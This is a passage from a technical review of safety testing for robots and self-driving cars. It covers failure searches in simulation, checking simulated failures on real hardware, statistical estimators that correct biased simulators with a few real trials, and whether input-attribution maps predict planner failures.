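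Diffusion found nine collisions, and the study classifies four of them as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it could. I doubt this. The required braking rises steeply as a gap closes, and on average it passed the truck's limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. An earlier response might have prevented some of these four crashes too.

### Grouping the truck's crashes

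A list of 300 crashes is hard to act on, so Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis to find common patterns. Each crash is a sequence of position errors over time, and the analysis describes it as the average sequence plus different amounts of a few basic patterns, which are chosen to capture as much of the variation between crashes as possible. They grouped the crashes from adaptive stress testing by these patterns, found three clusters and converted each into a typical sequence of errors, which they call an "eigenfailure".

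The largest values came just before the collisions, so engineers can see when errors matter most. Errors along the road affected the outcome more than errors across it. Replaying the typical sequences caused collisions in every scenario tested, so engineers could use these sequences as quick regression tests after a software change.

However, the analysis can only group the crashes it receives. Some sequences push the perceived position right before pushing it left, although only the leftward error is needed for a crash. The rightward push is an artifact of how the adversary learned, so the three clusters may reflect that one adversary more than the full range of the truck's weaknesses. The first three components also explained only 40% of the variation in errors along the road, so the typical sequences leave out much of the detail.

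### Searches for robot arms

When testing robot arms, testers can also vary colours, textures and object shapes, which are hard to list in advance. In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) instead search a learned space of images and descriptions. They first run a policy under various conditions and label each rollout as a success or failure. They then train a network to turn each image and task description into 512 numbers, so that rollouts with the same outcome lie close together. A reinforcement-learning agent moves through this space and receives a reward when the nearest labelled example is a failure, and a penalty for straying far from known examples or repeating itself.

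These moves require no new rollouts, so the search takes very little compute. The method ranks conditions by how likely the policy is to fail. On 500 pairs of one success and one failure, it identified the riskier condition 81% of the time on average, compared with 54% for the best general vision-language model tested. On conditions missing from its training data, accuracy ranged from 61% to 80% across four simulated tasks. In a small test on a real arm, it correctly ranked four objects, one of them new.

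Sagar and colleagues also used the rankings to repair a lifting policy. Retraining it on the highest-ranked failures raised its accuracy from 68% to 93%, while retraining on all the known failures took seven times as much data and reached only 85%. However, the agent learns what counts as a failure from the nearest labelled rollout. It can predict that a black table will cause failures because a dark red one did, but it will probably miss a hazard unlike anything in the labelled data.

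*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) maps failures by physical conditions such as friction, weight and the number of obstacles. The first stage spreads 20,000 simulated trials evenly over the possible values, half on each of two robot arms. The second stage runs 10,000 more on one of the arms, under conditions where that arm had succeeded 30–70% of the time. Adding these trials modestly raised the AUROC of a simple failure predictor, from 0.754 to 0.780. The arms followed a scripted controller, not a learned policy.

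For an object of mass *m* kilograms, Kim's fitted boundary gives the friction coefficient at which the arm succeeds half the time:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

The formula predicts that the arm will fail half the time at a friction coefficient of about 0.43 for a 100-gram object and 0.82 for a one-kilogram object, although the paper's text gives 0.62 for the latter. An engineer can use such a formula to choose a rubber coating for the gripper, for example. But this boundary is a poor limit for deployment, because an arm that fails half the time is far from safe. Even for a 100-gram object with the highest friction tested, the fitted model predicts failure in about 6% of trials. Concentrating tests around 50% success locates the boundary efficiently but reveals little about failures that occur once in 100,000 trials.

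### Failures that exist only in the simulator

A search for failures will also find ones caused by mistakes in the simulator. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016), a simulated robot lost its grip in 20% of tests, compared with 3% in experiments with people. The researchers made the handling more realistic by replacing placeholder values for the object's material and weight distribution, and for the limits of the robot's joints. A search run before that correction would have found many drops but revealed little about the real robot.

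Connecting a policy to a new simulator can also cause failures. Kim tested seven VLAs on 68 simulated industrial tasks, and none completed any, even in the easiest scenes, although one had scored 97.65% on LIBERO tasks in another simulator. Kim takes this as evidence that benchmark scores don't predict readiness for industry. That may be true, but the new simulator also had different images, objects and contact physics, and Kim suspects that one policy's 66 collisions came from a mismatch in the scale of its movements. Without trials on a real arm, Kim can't separate weaknesses in the policies from problems with the set-up.

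Some failures are hard to repeat even in the same simulator, which makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. A developer quoted in *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020) complained that simulators can give different results each time.

Rough simulators also miss failures. *SimFusion* (2026) combines a fast, simple driving simulator with a slower, more detailed one. It reran a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator in the detailed one, and 20% failed in one case study and 16% in another. A search that used only the simple simulator would have missed these failures.

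### Replaying failures on hardware

The most direct way to check a simulated failure is to recreate it with a real robot, as Choromanski and colleagues did with a few hazards generated in Veo. Few studies report what share of simulated failures also occurred in the real world.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a detailed simulation of a test track in California. In their scenario, a car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and continues. The search varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. The researchers then repeated selected cases on the track with a real car and a dummy. Of the eight runs based on unsafe simulations, five (62.5%) were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the runs based on safe simulations, 93.3% were safe.

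The simulator was useful for choosing which cases to run on the track, since the cases it marked as unsafe went wrong there about nine times as often as the others. But with only eight runs, the 95% confidence interval for the share of simulated failures reproduced on the track is about 24% to 91%.

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) tested a search-and-rescue drone system in simulation by sending commands at awkward moments, such as having a pilot take control during take-off. Of 11,160 simulated flights, 77 failed, revealing 11 apparent faults. Three were false alarms caused by an error in the automatic checker. The paper tested six of the remaining eight on a real drone. Four reappeared, and the two that did not were due to differences between simulation and reality.

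The search was still worthwhile, because the drone's developers had found only one of the eight faults in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. Most of the faults were in how the software handles commands, which is much the same in simulation and in real flight. Failures that depend on friction or contact might reappear less often on a real robot.

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches for object shapes that make a robot arm's policy fail, deforming each object within limits set by the user. It reports how far performance fell rather than how many failures were reproduced. With physical versions of these shapes, success fell from 90% to as low as 22.5%, and further training on a difficult shape brought it back up to as much as 90%. These failures may have transferred so well partly because shape is easier to copy accurately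 than friction.

Across the car and drone studies, 9 of 14 attempts reproduced the simulated failure. The total is small and mixes repeated runs with distinct faults, so the rate of about two-thirds is only a rough guide. The total also leaves out failures that nobody could safely or practically test. The drone researchers skipped one fault because it might have caused a crash, and another because they couldn't control the quality of the satellite signal.

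## Combining simulation with a few real trials

Replaying a simulated failure on hardware shows that it can happen, but not how often. To estimate the rate, testers can run a modest number of real trials and use them to correct the estimate from a much larger number of simulated ones. The simulator can be badly biased, as long as the simulated robot tends to fail in the same trials as the real one. With good simulators, this has cut the number of real trials needed by a fifth or more, but the reduction is almost zero for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 trials.

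### Correcting a biased simulator

A paired trial is a real trial plus a simulation of the same conditions. Let *Yᵢ* be the real score and *Sᵢ* the simulated score in paired trial *i*, and let *S′ⱼ* be the score in extra simulated run *j*. With *n* paired trials and *N* extra runs, the estimate of real performance is

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ S′ⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Sᵢ)

The first term is the simulator's prediction, and the second corrects it by adding the average difference between real and simulated scores. If the simulator scores every trial 20 points too low, the second term adds 20 points. The estimate is right on average for any simulator, as long as the paired trials and the extra runs use conditions drawn from the same distribution.

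Suppose testers run 100 paired trials of a robot arm. It succeeds in both simulation and reality in 68 trials, only in reality in 10, only in simulation in 2, and in neither in 20. The real success rate is 78% and the simulated rate is 70%, so the correction is +8 points. If the arm succeeds in 74% of 10,000 extra simulated runs, the corrected estimate of its real success rate is 82%. This is higher than the 78% in the real trials because the paired conditions were harder than usual for the simulated arm, and so probably for the real one too.

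The two terms are independent, so their variances add:

Var(μ̂) = Var(S)/N + Var(Y − S)/n

Var(Y − S) = σ_Y² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Yσ_S

Here σ_Y and σ_S are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, and ρ is the correlation between them across paired trials. In the example, Var(S) is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 and Var(Y − S) is 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136. The standard error is √(0.21/10,000 + 0.1136/100), or 3.4 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for the real trials alone. Without the simulator, the same precision would take about 148 real trials.

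A poor simulator makes the estimate worse. The correction has a smaller variance than the real scores only if ρ, the correlation between simulated and real scores, is greater than σ_S/(2σ_Y). This threshold is 0.5 when the simulated and real scores are equally spread out.

### Weighting the simulator

Testers can avoid this problem by giving the simulator a weight, β. Statisticians call this the method of control variates. If Ȳ and S̄ are the average real and simulated scores in the paired trials, and S̄′ is the average in the extra runs, then

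μ̂ = Ȳ + β(S̄′ − S̄)

Setting β to 1 gives the original estimate, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator. With unlimited simulation, S̄′ has no random error, and the variance is

(σ_Y² − 2βρσ_Yσ_S + β²σ_S²)/n

This is smallest when β = ρσ_Y/σ_S. Substituting that value gives

Var(μ̂) = (1 − ρ²)σ_Y²/n

A ρ of 0.9 therefore leaves 19% of the variance, so 100 paired trials are as informative as about 526 unpaired real ones. But a ρ of 0.5 leaves 75%, and 0.3 leaves 91%. In the example, ρ is about 0.71, so the ideal weight (0.64) would roughly halve the variance.

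### Agreement trial by trial

The ρ in these formulas is the correlation between simulated and real outcomes across individual trials of the policy under test. Most published correlations instead compare success rates across policies. Suppose five policies succeed in 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of trials, both in simulation and in reality, but for each policy, which trials fail in simulation is unrelated to which fail in reality. The correlation across policies is 1, but ρ is 0 for each policy, so the simulator can't replace even one real trial. Pooling the trials of all five policies would give a misleading correlation of 0.32, which comes entirely from the differences between policies.

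*SceneRig* measured how well simulation matched reality on both success rates and individual outcomes. Across ten combinations of policy and task, its simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.92, but the outcomes matched in only 69% of 100 individual rollouts. If about half the rollouts succeeded in each domain, the correlation between individual outcomes, ρ, would be 0.38, and simulation would reduce the number of real trials needed by only 14%. For SimFoundry, the success rates had a correlation of 0.84 across the combinations and the outcomes matched in 54% of rollouts, so the reduction would be less than 1% under the same assumption.

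Chance limits ρ, the correlation between simulated and real outcomes, even for a perfect simulator. Suppose a policy succeeds 60% of the time in half of all conditions and always succeeds in the rest. If a perfect simulator runs each condition once, ρ is only 0.25, because a repeated trial can turn out differently. Averaging many simulated runs of each condition raises ρ to 0.5, the highest any simulator can reach, so testers can save at most ρ², or 25%, of their real trials.

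### Savings on real robots

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) present SureSim, their version of the first estimator, in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. It builds on prediction-powered inference, a framework for correcting many predictions with a few true measurements. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from one photograph. A real arm tried to pick up and place the objects, and they gave partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. To raise ρ, they averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions for each real starting position.

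SureSim's confidence intervals are valid for any number of trials, provided the scores have known limits, the conditions are independent draws from one distribution, and testers choose at random which ones to run on hardware. The experiment only approximated these requirements, because the extra simulated objects came from an online library rather than the collection of real objects. The researchers did remove kinds of object with no real counterpart. But if the library objects are easier to grasp than the real ones, the estimate will be too high, and testers can't detect this error from the paired trials.

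In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used control variates for cars and a four-legged robot. For the cars, they rebuilt recorded drives in simulation and compared measurements such as the closest distance to another vehicle. For the robot, they measured how accurately it followed a commanded velocity for two seconds.

| Test | Paired trials | ρ | Saving in real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
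| Arm, policy trained on one object | 60 objects, 5 positions each | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Arm, π0, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Arm, π0, three easier positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |
| Car, closest distance at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | 83% (138 instead of 807) |
| Four-legged robot | 200 | 0.07 | Under 1% |
| Four-legged robot, with a learned correction | 200 | 0.62 | About 6% |

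The two π0 rows differ only in where the object started. When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, the simulator no longer predicted which trials would fail. This is worrying for safety testing because a good policy's remaining failures may be just as hard to predict.

The car result is the most impressive but also the easiest case. The simulator replayed drives by the same driving policy, so the simulated car would pass other vehicles at nearly the same distance as the real one. Because ρ was so high, the main limit on variance reduction was the number of extra simulated events (781), and more simulation would have reduced the variance further.

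For the four-legged robot, Luo, Yang and colleagues used some of the pairs to train a small model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. They write that matching the improvement without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but that figure seems to leave out the pairs used for training. With those pairs counted, the variance fell by about 6%, the same reduction that about a dozen more real trials would have given.

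Control variates also have a weaker guarantee than SureSim. Testers must estimate the variance from the same small set of pairs, and if they underestimate it, the confidence interval is too narrow. In a test by Badithela and colleagues that used one simulator as a stand-in for reality, the control-variate intervals became less reliable as the number of simulated runs grew.

Pairing real trials with simulated ones also takes work, because somebody has to recreate each real scene. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson et al., 2026) instead trains a neural network to predict real scores from whatever data a developer has, such as simulations, earlier policies or driving in other cities. The prediction replaces the simulator's output in the estimate. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4%, but the correction still needs real trials from the conditions where the robot will operate.

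### Betting on the next trial

Sequential betting needs no pairs. In the version by Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, testers keep a running estimate, τ, and a bank of simulators, each reduced to an average score and a variance. Before each real trial, they combine these into one average, *m*, and one variance, *v*, giving more weight to simulators that have predicted well so far. They then place an imaginary bet on whether the next score will be above or below τ. Its size is

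b = λ|m − τ|/v

up to a maximum of 1, where λ sets how cautious the betting is. The final estimate is the average of the real scores, weighted by the size of the bets.

The next trial counts for much more when τ is far from *m* than when it is close. The estimate therefore tends to settle near the simulators' prediction, which helps if the prediction is good but adds bias if it isn't. Mahboob and colleagues prove that betting has a lower expected squared error than a plain average exactly when it reduces the variance by more than the square of the bias.

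A test of the method used a real arm that moved a bucket about 10 cm, with 119 trials to establish its average placement error. The simulators were invented probability distributions unrelated to the arm. Most banks of these simulators still gave a better estimate than a plain average of up to 30 trials, although a deliberately skewed bank did not. The 90 test sequences were overlapping stretches of the same 119 trials, so they provide much less evidence than 90 separate experiments would.

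Mahboob and colleagues also compared betting with their own reproduction of SureSim on a simulated humanoid, using 30 "real" trials and 50 simulated ones. SureSim did worse than a plain average, but it matched betting when given 3,200 extra simulated runs. They report how often betting performs better, but not how many real trials it saves.

The original method gives a single number with no margin of error. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, add a confidence interval by betting against every possible value of the true average. For a candidate value μ₀, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money, and each real score *y* multiplies it by

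1 + λ(y − μ₀)

Here λ is the gambler's stake, which the simulators help to choose. If μ₀ is the true average, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. Testers can therefore rule out every candidate μ₀ for which the gambler reaches 20 units, and the remaining values form a 95% confidence interval. This interval stays valid however bad the simulators are and however often testers check the results, as long as the trials are independent and conditions don't change.

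*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026), by the same researchers, reports intervals 51.6% narrower on average than those of nine comparison methods, or about 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer. These averages don't show how the intervals compare with those of the best of the nine methods.

### One failure in 10,000 trials

Suppose a robot injures someone in 1 of 10,000 trials. A set of 100 real trials then has a 99% chance of including no injury. If the simulator produces no injuries either, because nobody modelled the hazard, every paired difference is zero, and so is SureSim's estimate of the injury rate. In the remaining 1% of cases, the real trials include an injury and the estimate jumps to about 1%, which is 100 times the true rate. The estimate is therefore correct on average over many sets of trials, but far off for any single set.

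SureSim's confidence interval would still be valid, because it allows for failures that the sample missed. With no variation among the paired differences, a simple standard error would be zero, wrongly suggesting perfect precision. Control variates have the same problem, and testers can't calculate ρ without any real failures.

The betting interval has an exact limit. After a trial without a failure, the most that the gambler's money can grow is by a factor of 1/(1 − μ₀). After *n* such trials, the gambler can have reached 20 units only if

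(1 − μ₀)⁻ⁿ ≥ 20

Solving this for μ₀ gives the rule of three again, so after 100 trials without a failure, even ideal betting can't lower the upper bound on the failure rate below about 3%. Any method that remains valid however bad the simulator is has this kind of limit, because a robot that fails in 1% of trials still has a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure.

A very good simulator would reduce the number of real trials needed if testers already knew that it was good. Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 10% takes about a million real trials. A ρ of 0.9 would reduce that to 190,000, and reducing it to 100 would require a ρ of about 0.99995. If the simulator and the real robot fail equally often, then for rare failures ρ is roughly the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces in the matching trial. Checking even a ρ of 0.9 would therefore require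 many real failures.

These methods are much better at showing that a simulator misses common failures. In ManiGuard's Clutter task, the simulator produced no violations, but the real arm produced them in 32% of rollouts. Twenty paired trials would probably have included about six violations, and the correction would have moved the estimate close to the real rate.

### Estimates for each scenario

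A good average can also hide a specific danger, as the robotaxi recalls showed. Luo, Yang and colleagues note this weakness and make separate estimates for intersections and curved roads.

Estimating the failure rate separately for each scenario can help testers direct real trials to the scenarios that need them. Suppose strong glare makes up 1% of a robot's operation. If 300 trials in glare produce no failures, the failure rate in glare is at most about 1%, so glare adds at most about 1 in 10,000 to the overall failure rate. But testers would still need about 30,000 trials without a failure to support a similar bound for the other 99% of operation, unless they have another reason to believe the robot is safe there.

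Dividing a small number of real trials evenly among scenarios works badly. If 100 trials are spread over ten scenarios, each gets only ten, and ten trials without a failure leave an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. Data from one scenario can sometimes help in another. Luo, Yang and colleagues found that a model trained only on other kinds of driving scene improved their predictions for intersections. Sharing data this way makes the estimates more precise, but only for events that occur in the data.

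### Near misses and severity

Testers can learn more from 100 trials by measuring something that varies from trial to trial, such as how close a car came to a collision or how hard a robot arm pressed on an object. These measurements are difficult to turn into a failure rate. For example, an average closest distance of 10 metres doesn't show how often the car collides.

Near misses offer one route, using a two-level version of the subset simulation formula:

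P(collision) = P(near miss) × P(collision given a near miss)

Suppose near misses occur in 5 of 100 real trials, and 1 in 500 simulated near misses becomes a collision. The estimated collision rate is then 1 in 10,000 trials. If the simulated brakes are too good and 1 in 50 real near misses becomes a collision, the true rate is ten times higher. Testers could check this by staging near misses on a track, but they would need about 1,500 without a collision to support the claim that at most 1 in 500 becomes one. Like subset simulation, this method misses collisions that aren't preceded by a near miss.

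Simulators may also predict near misses less well than they predict average distances. Luo, Yang and colleagues compared a driving simulation in which other cars follow fixed paths with a more computationally demanding one in which they react. At intersections, the correlation ρ between the two simulations was about 0.43 for how often the time to collision fell below one second, which would reduce the number of reactive runs needed by at most 18%.

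Severity scores require an assumption about the shape of the tail. Suppose an arm's peak contact force exceeds 50 newtons in 10% of real trials and 100 newtons in 1%. If exceeding a threshold becomes ten times rarer with every additional 50 newtons, the force will exceed 200 newtons in 1 of 10,000 trials. If it becomes ten times rarer with every doubling of the threshold, the force will exceed 200 newtons in 1 of 1,000. Both curves fit the two measurements, and 100 trials would contain only about one force above 100 newtons, too few to choose between them. Engineers may be able to choose on physical grounds, for example if the motor can't push harder than 150 newtons. But a curve fitted to ordinary contacts would not account for forces with a different cause, such as a faulty sensor that makes the arm swing at full speed.

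## Predicting unsafe behaviour from input attribution

Input attribution scores how much each part of the input influenced a policy's decision, whereas the methods so far judge a policy by what it does. Researchers often draw these scores over the camera image as a saliency map. They hope to catch a policy that relies on the wrong evidence before it fails. For the car described earlier that had learned to brake when its own dashboard light came on, a good saliency map would highlight the dashboard instead of the road.

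In 2026, researchers found that attribution predicts the errors of self-driving planners better than chance. But if it were used to warn of rare failures, almost all of its warnings would be false.

### Three ways to score an image

A gradient method scores each pixel by how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. For an image *x* and an output *S*(*x*), such as braking force, the score of pixel *i* is ∂S/∂xᵢ. This is quick to calculate, but it can miss evidence that the decision depends on. Suppose a car brakes with force S = min(1, 2b), where *b* is the brightness of the brake lights ahead, from 0 to 1. At full brightness, dimming the lights slightly doesn't change the braking force, so the gradient is zero, even though the lights are the only reason the car is braking.

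Integrated gradients, one of several methods that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) describe in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, avoids this by adding up the gradients as the image fades in from a blank baseline, x̄:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ S′(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

In the example, the gradient is 2 for the first half of the fade and 0 for the second half. The brake lights therefore score 1, which accounts for all of the braking.

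A masking method hides part of the image, runs the policy again and measures how much the output changes. This tests directly whether the policy depends on that part, but it takes many runs. Hiding one region at a time also misses evidence that appears twice. If either of two brake lights is enough to make the car brake, hiding one changes nothing, so both score zero. RISE, a widely used method, deals with this by hiding many random regions at once and averaging the results. But masked images look unnatural, and a policy may react to the grey or blurred patch itself.

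A transformer, the type of network behind most VLAs, divides an image into patches and calculates weights for how much each patch draws on the others. An attention map adds up the weights that each patch receives. This takes almost no extra computation because the transformer has already calculated the weights. However, the map measures where information flows inside the network, and later layers may not use that information to compute the action.

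### From explanation to warning

*MAEA* (Jain, Tamarapalli and colleagues, 2023; first presented at a workshop in 2022) applied attribution to four embodied policies that follow written household instructions in simulation. Each policy receives a camera image, the instruction and its own previous action. At the layer where the network combines these inputs, the researchers multiplied each input value by its gradient and calculated each source's share of the total. One policy relied mainly on images, another slightly favoured the instruction, and the other two were more balanced.

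These shares could be useful warnings. A policy that relies heavily on its previous action may be repeating what it just did, like the video-game driver that had more collisions when it could see its recent path. Jain and colleagues suggested using attribution to rank and group failures before deployment but didn't test whether it predicts them.

An earlier system, ThirdEye, turned attention maps into failure warnings for a car in a driving simulator. One version scored each map by averaging its pixels. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) points out that calculating such maps during a drive takes considerable computing power.

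### Attribution over six cameras

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, tested the idea on planners that turn images from six cameras around a car into a path for the car to follow. Their software divides the images into small regions and looks for the ones that matter most to the planned path. Let ŷ be the path planned from the full images, ŷ(S) the path when only the set of regions *S* is visible, and ŷ(V∖S) the path when only *S* is hidden. The score of the set is

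F(S) = −λ₁‖ŷ(S) − ŷ‖ + λ₂‖ŷ(V∖S) − ŷ‖

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. A set scores well if it is enough on its own to reproduce the path and if the path changes a lot without it. The search adds groups of neighbouring regions one at a time, always choosing the group that raises *F* the most, and then ranks the regions within each group. Each region's attribution is the amount by which it raised *F*.

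Yang and colleagues reduce each map to three statistics. Entropy measures how widely the attribution is spread over all the pixels. If *p* is each pixel's share of the total, then

H = −Σ p ln p

This measure is low when a few pixels have most of the attribution. Spatial variance is the average squared distance of the attribution from its centre within each camera's image, with more weight on cameras with more attribution. It is low when the attribution forms a tight cluster.

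The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, measures how unevenly the attribution is divided among the cameras. If camera *c* has total attribution *m_c* and there are *C* cameras, then

Gini = Σ_c Σ_c′ |m_c − m_c′| / (2C Σ_c m_c)

With six cameras, this is 0 if they all have the same amount and 0.83 if one camera has everything.

A planner that depends on one small area of the image may be fragile, because glare or a passing lorry could hide that area. But narrow reliance can also be correct. When a pedestrian steps into the road, a good planner should depend heavily on the few pixels that show the pedestrian. Whether these statistics indicate danger therefore needs to be tested.

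### Results for three planners

Yang and colleagues calculated the statistics for three planners on 150 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and compared the results with two measures of risk. Trajectory error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. A predicted collision means that the planned path would overlap the recorded position of an obstacle.

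To check whether the statistics merely reflected busy scenes, they also tried to predict risk from the number of visible objects, how spread out the objects were, and how unevenly they were divided among the cameras. The table gives the rank correlation with trajectory error, followed by the AUROC for predicted collisions.

| Planner | Attribution | Objects in the scene | Attribution from RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
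| BridgeAD | 0.310 / 0.768 | 0.137 / 0.611 | 0.205 / 0.642 |
| UniAD | 0.299 / 0.770 | 0.034 / 0.552 | 0.226 / 0.651 |
| GenAD | 0.307 / 0.765 | 0.231 / 0.635 | 0.292 / 0.728 |

On average, attribution had a correlation of about 0.30 with trajectory error and an AUROC of 0.77 for predicted collisions. The correlation is weak, accounting for only about 9% of the variation in the rankings. The AUROC is more useful, and well above that of the object counts. It was still between 0.76 and 0.78 when the statistics were fitted to 80% of the scenes and tested on the rest.

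RISE was weaker, with an average AUROC of 0.67, and its maps were less faithful to the planners. The researchers tested faithfulness separately by restoring regions in order of importance and measuring how quickly the original path returned, then removing regions in the same order and measuring how quickly the path was lost. RISE did worse than their own method in both tests on all three planners. This suggests that the predictions depend on how well a map reflects what the planner uses, although two methods are too few to establish a pattern.

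The most informative statistic also depended on the planner. It was entropy for BridgeAD and UniAD, but spatial variance for GenAD. A developer would therefore need to fit the score to each planner, using examples of that planner's failures. This is easy for common errors but impossible for a failure that hasn't happened yet, because there are no examples of it.

The planners never drove in a closed loop, so a predicted collision might not have happened. The planner could have corrected its path a moment later, or the other driver could have braked. A large trajectory error can also be harmless, for example if the planner gives a cyclist more room than the human driver did. Yang and colleagues recommend closed-loop testing as well and warn against treating the AUROC as a safety certificate.

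### Simpler predictors

Yang and colleagues also tested ten more facts about each scene, including the car's speed and the number of approaching vehicles. For UniAD, speed alone had a correlation of 0.399 with trajectory error, compared with 0.299 for all three attribution statistics. A fast car covers more ground, so a small misjudgement can put the planned path metres away from the recorded one. Adding attribution to the ten facts raised the correlation to 0.478. Speed was barely better than chance at predicting UniAD's collisions, with an AUROC of 0.509.

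They left out anything calculated from the planned path because they considered it too close to the outcomes they were trying to predict. This makes sense for testing whether attribution contains more than a description of the scene. But an engineer building an alarm would use the path, since it is available before the car moves.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) used the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path to predict large trajectory errors in another planner, VAD, with an AUROC of 0.924. The planner and the outcome differed from those in the attribution study, so this doesn't prove that attribution would lose a direct comparison. But any attribution alarm should have to outperform this baseline, which takes much less compute.

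### One true alarm in 1,800

An AUROC of 0.77 doesn't by itself give the number of failures an alarm would catch. A standard way to estimate it is to assume that the scores of successes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of failures follow the same distribution shifted up by *d*. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *z*. An AUROC of 0.77 corresponds to a *d* of about 1.04. To go off in only 5% of successes, the alarm needs a threshold of 1.645. The share of failures above that threshold is

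1 − Φ(1.645 − 1.045) ≈ 27%

Suppose 1 decision in 10,000 leads to a failure. In a million decisions, there would be 100 failures, and the alarm would catch about 27 of them. It would also go off in 5% of the other 999,900 decisions, giving about 50,000 false alarms. About 1 alarm in 1,800 would be true. If the car made two decisions a second, it would have a false alarm roughly every ten seconds.

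Nearly all alarms would still be false with a stricter threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 1 alarm in 490 would be true, and the alarm would catch only 2 of the 100 failures. Even a score with an AUROC of 0.99, which would catch 95 of the failures at a 5% false-alarm rate, would have only about 1 true alarm in 530.

Real scores may not be normally distributed, so the 27% is only an estimate. But if the alarm goes off in 5% of successes, at most about 1 alarm in 500 can be true, whatever the distribution, because there are only 100 failures to catch.

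### Choosing which scenes to test

False alarms matter much less when the score only selects scenes for further testing, because an unnecessary test just wastes some time, while an unnecessary emergency stop could cause a crash. Suppose a developer has a million recorded scenes, 100 of which would make the planner fail, and can test only 50,000. A random selection would contain about 5 of the failures, while the 50,000 highest-scoring scenes would contain about 27, under the same assumptions as before.

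Yang and colleagues' results support this use, at least for common errors. In scenes not used for fitting, they tried to identify the 10% of cases with the largest trajectory errors from their attribution scores. The 10% of cases with the highest scores included 40–42% of these, about four times as many as a random selection would. The top 20% included 61–64%.

However, scoring takes about 3 minutes per scene for GenAD and 21 minutes for UniAD, because the planner has to run again for each masked version. Finding 27 failures by random testing would take about 274,000 tests. Scoring all million scenes and testing 50,000 therefore saves computing time only if each test takes more than about 13 minutes for GenAD, or an hour and a half for UniAD. A run in a fast simulator takes far less time, so the developer might as well run more simulations instead. The score is more useful for choosing scenes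 to rebuild on a test track or have experts review.

The developer should also test some low-scoring scenes at random. In this example they contain 73 of the 100 failures.

### Masking inputs to robot arms

A robot arm's camera image often divides fairly clearly into things that matter to the task and things that don't. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, use this to measure how much a VLA relies on irrelevant parts of the scene. They blur random patches of the camera images and record how much the policy's action changes. The Interventional Significance Score (ISS) of patch *i* is

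ISSᵢ = [1 / (N(1 − p))] Σₖ (1 − mᵢₖ) ‖âₖ − a‖²

Here *a* is the original action, *âₖ* is the action under mask *k*, and *mᵢₖ* is 1 if that mask leaves patch *i* visible and 0 if the mask blurs it. *N* is the number of masks, usually 100, and *p* is the chance that a patch stays visible. The score estimates the average change in the action when patch *i* is blurred. Because other patches are blurred at the same time, even an unimportant patch gets a positive score, so only the ranking of the patches is meaningful.

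The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) is the share of the top-scoring part of the map that falls on irrelevant things, such as walls, reflections and distracting objects. If 30 of the 100 top-scoring patches are on the wall, the NMR is 30%. A perfect policy should have a ratio close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on those and 23 unfamiliar ones, with 25 trials per task and five random seeds. The correlation between NMR and success rate was −0.77, so the policy tended to fail more often at tasks where it relied more on irrelevant things. They tried five cutoffs for the top-scoring part of the map, and the 10% cutoff gave this correlation, the strongest of the five.

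This is a strong correlation, but part of it may reflect whether the policy had practised the task. The policy succeeded in 59% of trials on the familiar tasks and 24% on the unfamiliar ones, and a list of the training tasks would predict some of that difference without any masking. A correlation among the unfamiliar tasks alone would be better evidence that NMR predicts generalisation. The study also covers only one policy, and because it compares average success rates for whole tasks, it doesn't show that NMR can predict which trial of a task will fail.

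The researchers also compared ISS with attention maps. They altered irrelevant parts of the image in three ways and checked whether larger changes in the action came with larger changes in the map. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for ISS and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention. This test somewhat favours ISS because ISS is calculated from changes in the action. ISS takes 5.18 seconds per decision, about 66 times as long as running the policy once, so it is suitable for testing but too slow for a live alarm.

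Deciding what counts as irrelevant can be difficult too. A simulator can label every object, but a real camera image needs separate software to label them, and its mistakes carry over into the NMR. Some background may also be useful. A shadow, for example, can help a policy judge the height of the gripper. *VLA-Trace* (2026) found that hiding the background lowered the average success of every policy it tested. This could mean that the policies had learned a bad shortcut or that they used the surroundings sensibly to find their way. To find out which, testers would have to move the task to a different room and see whether the policies still work.

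### Maps that survive random weights

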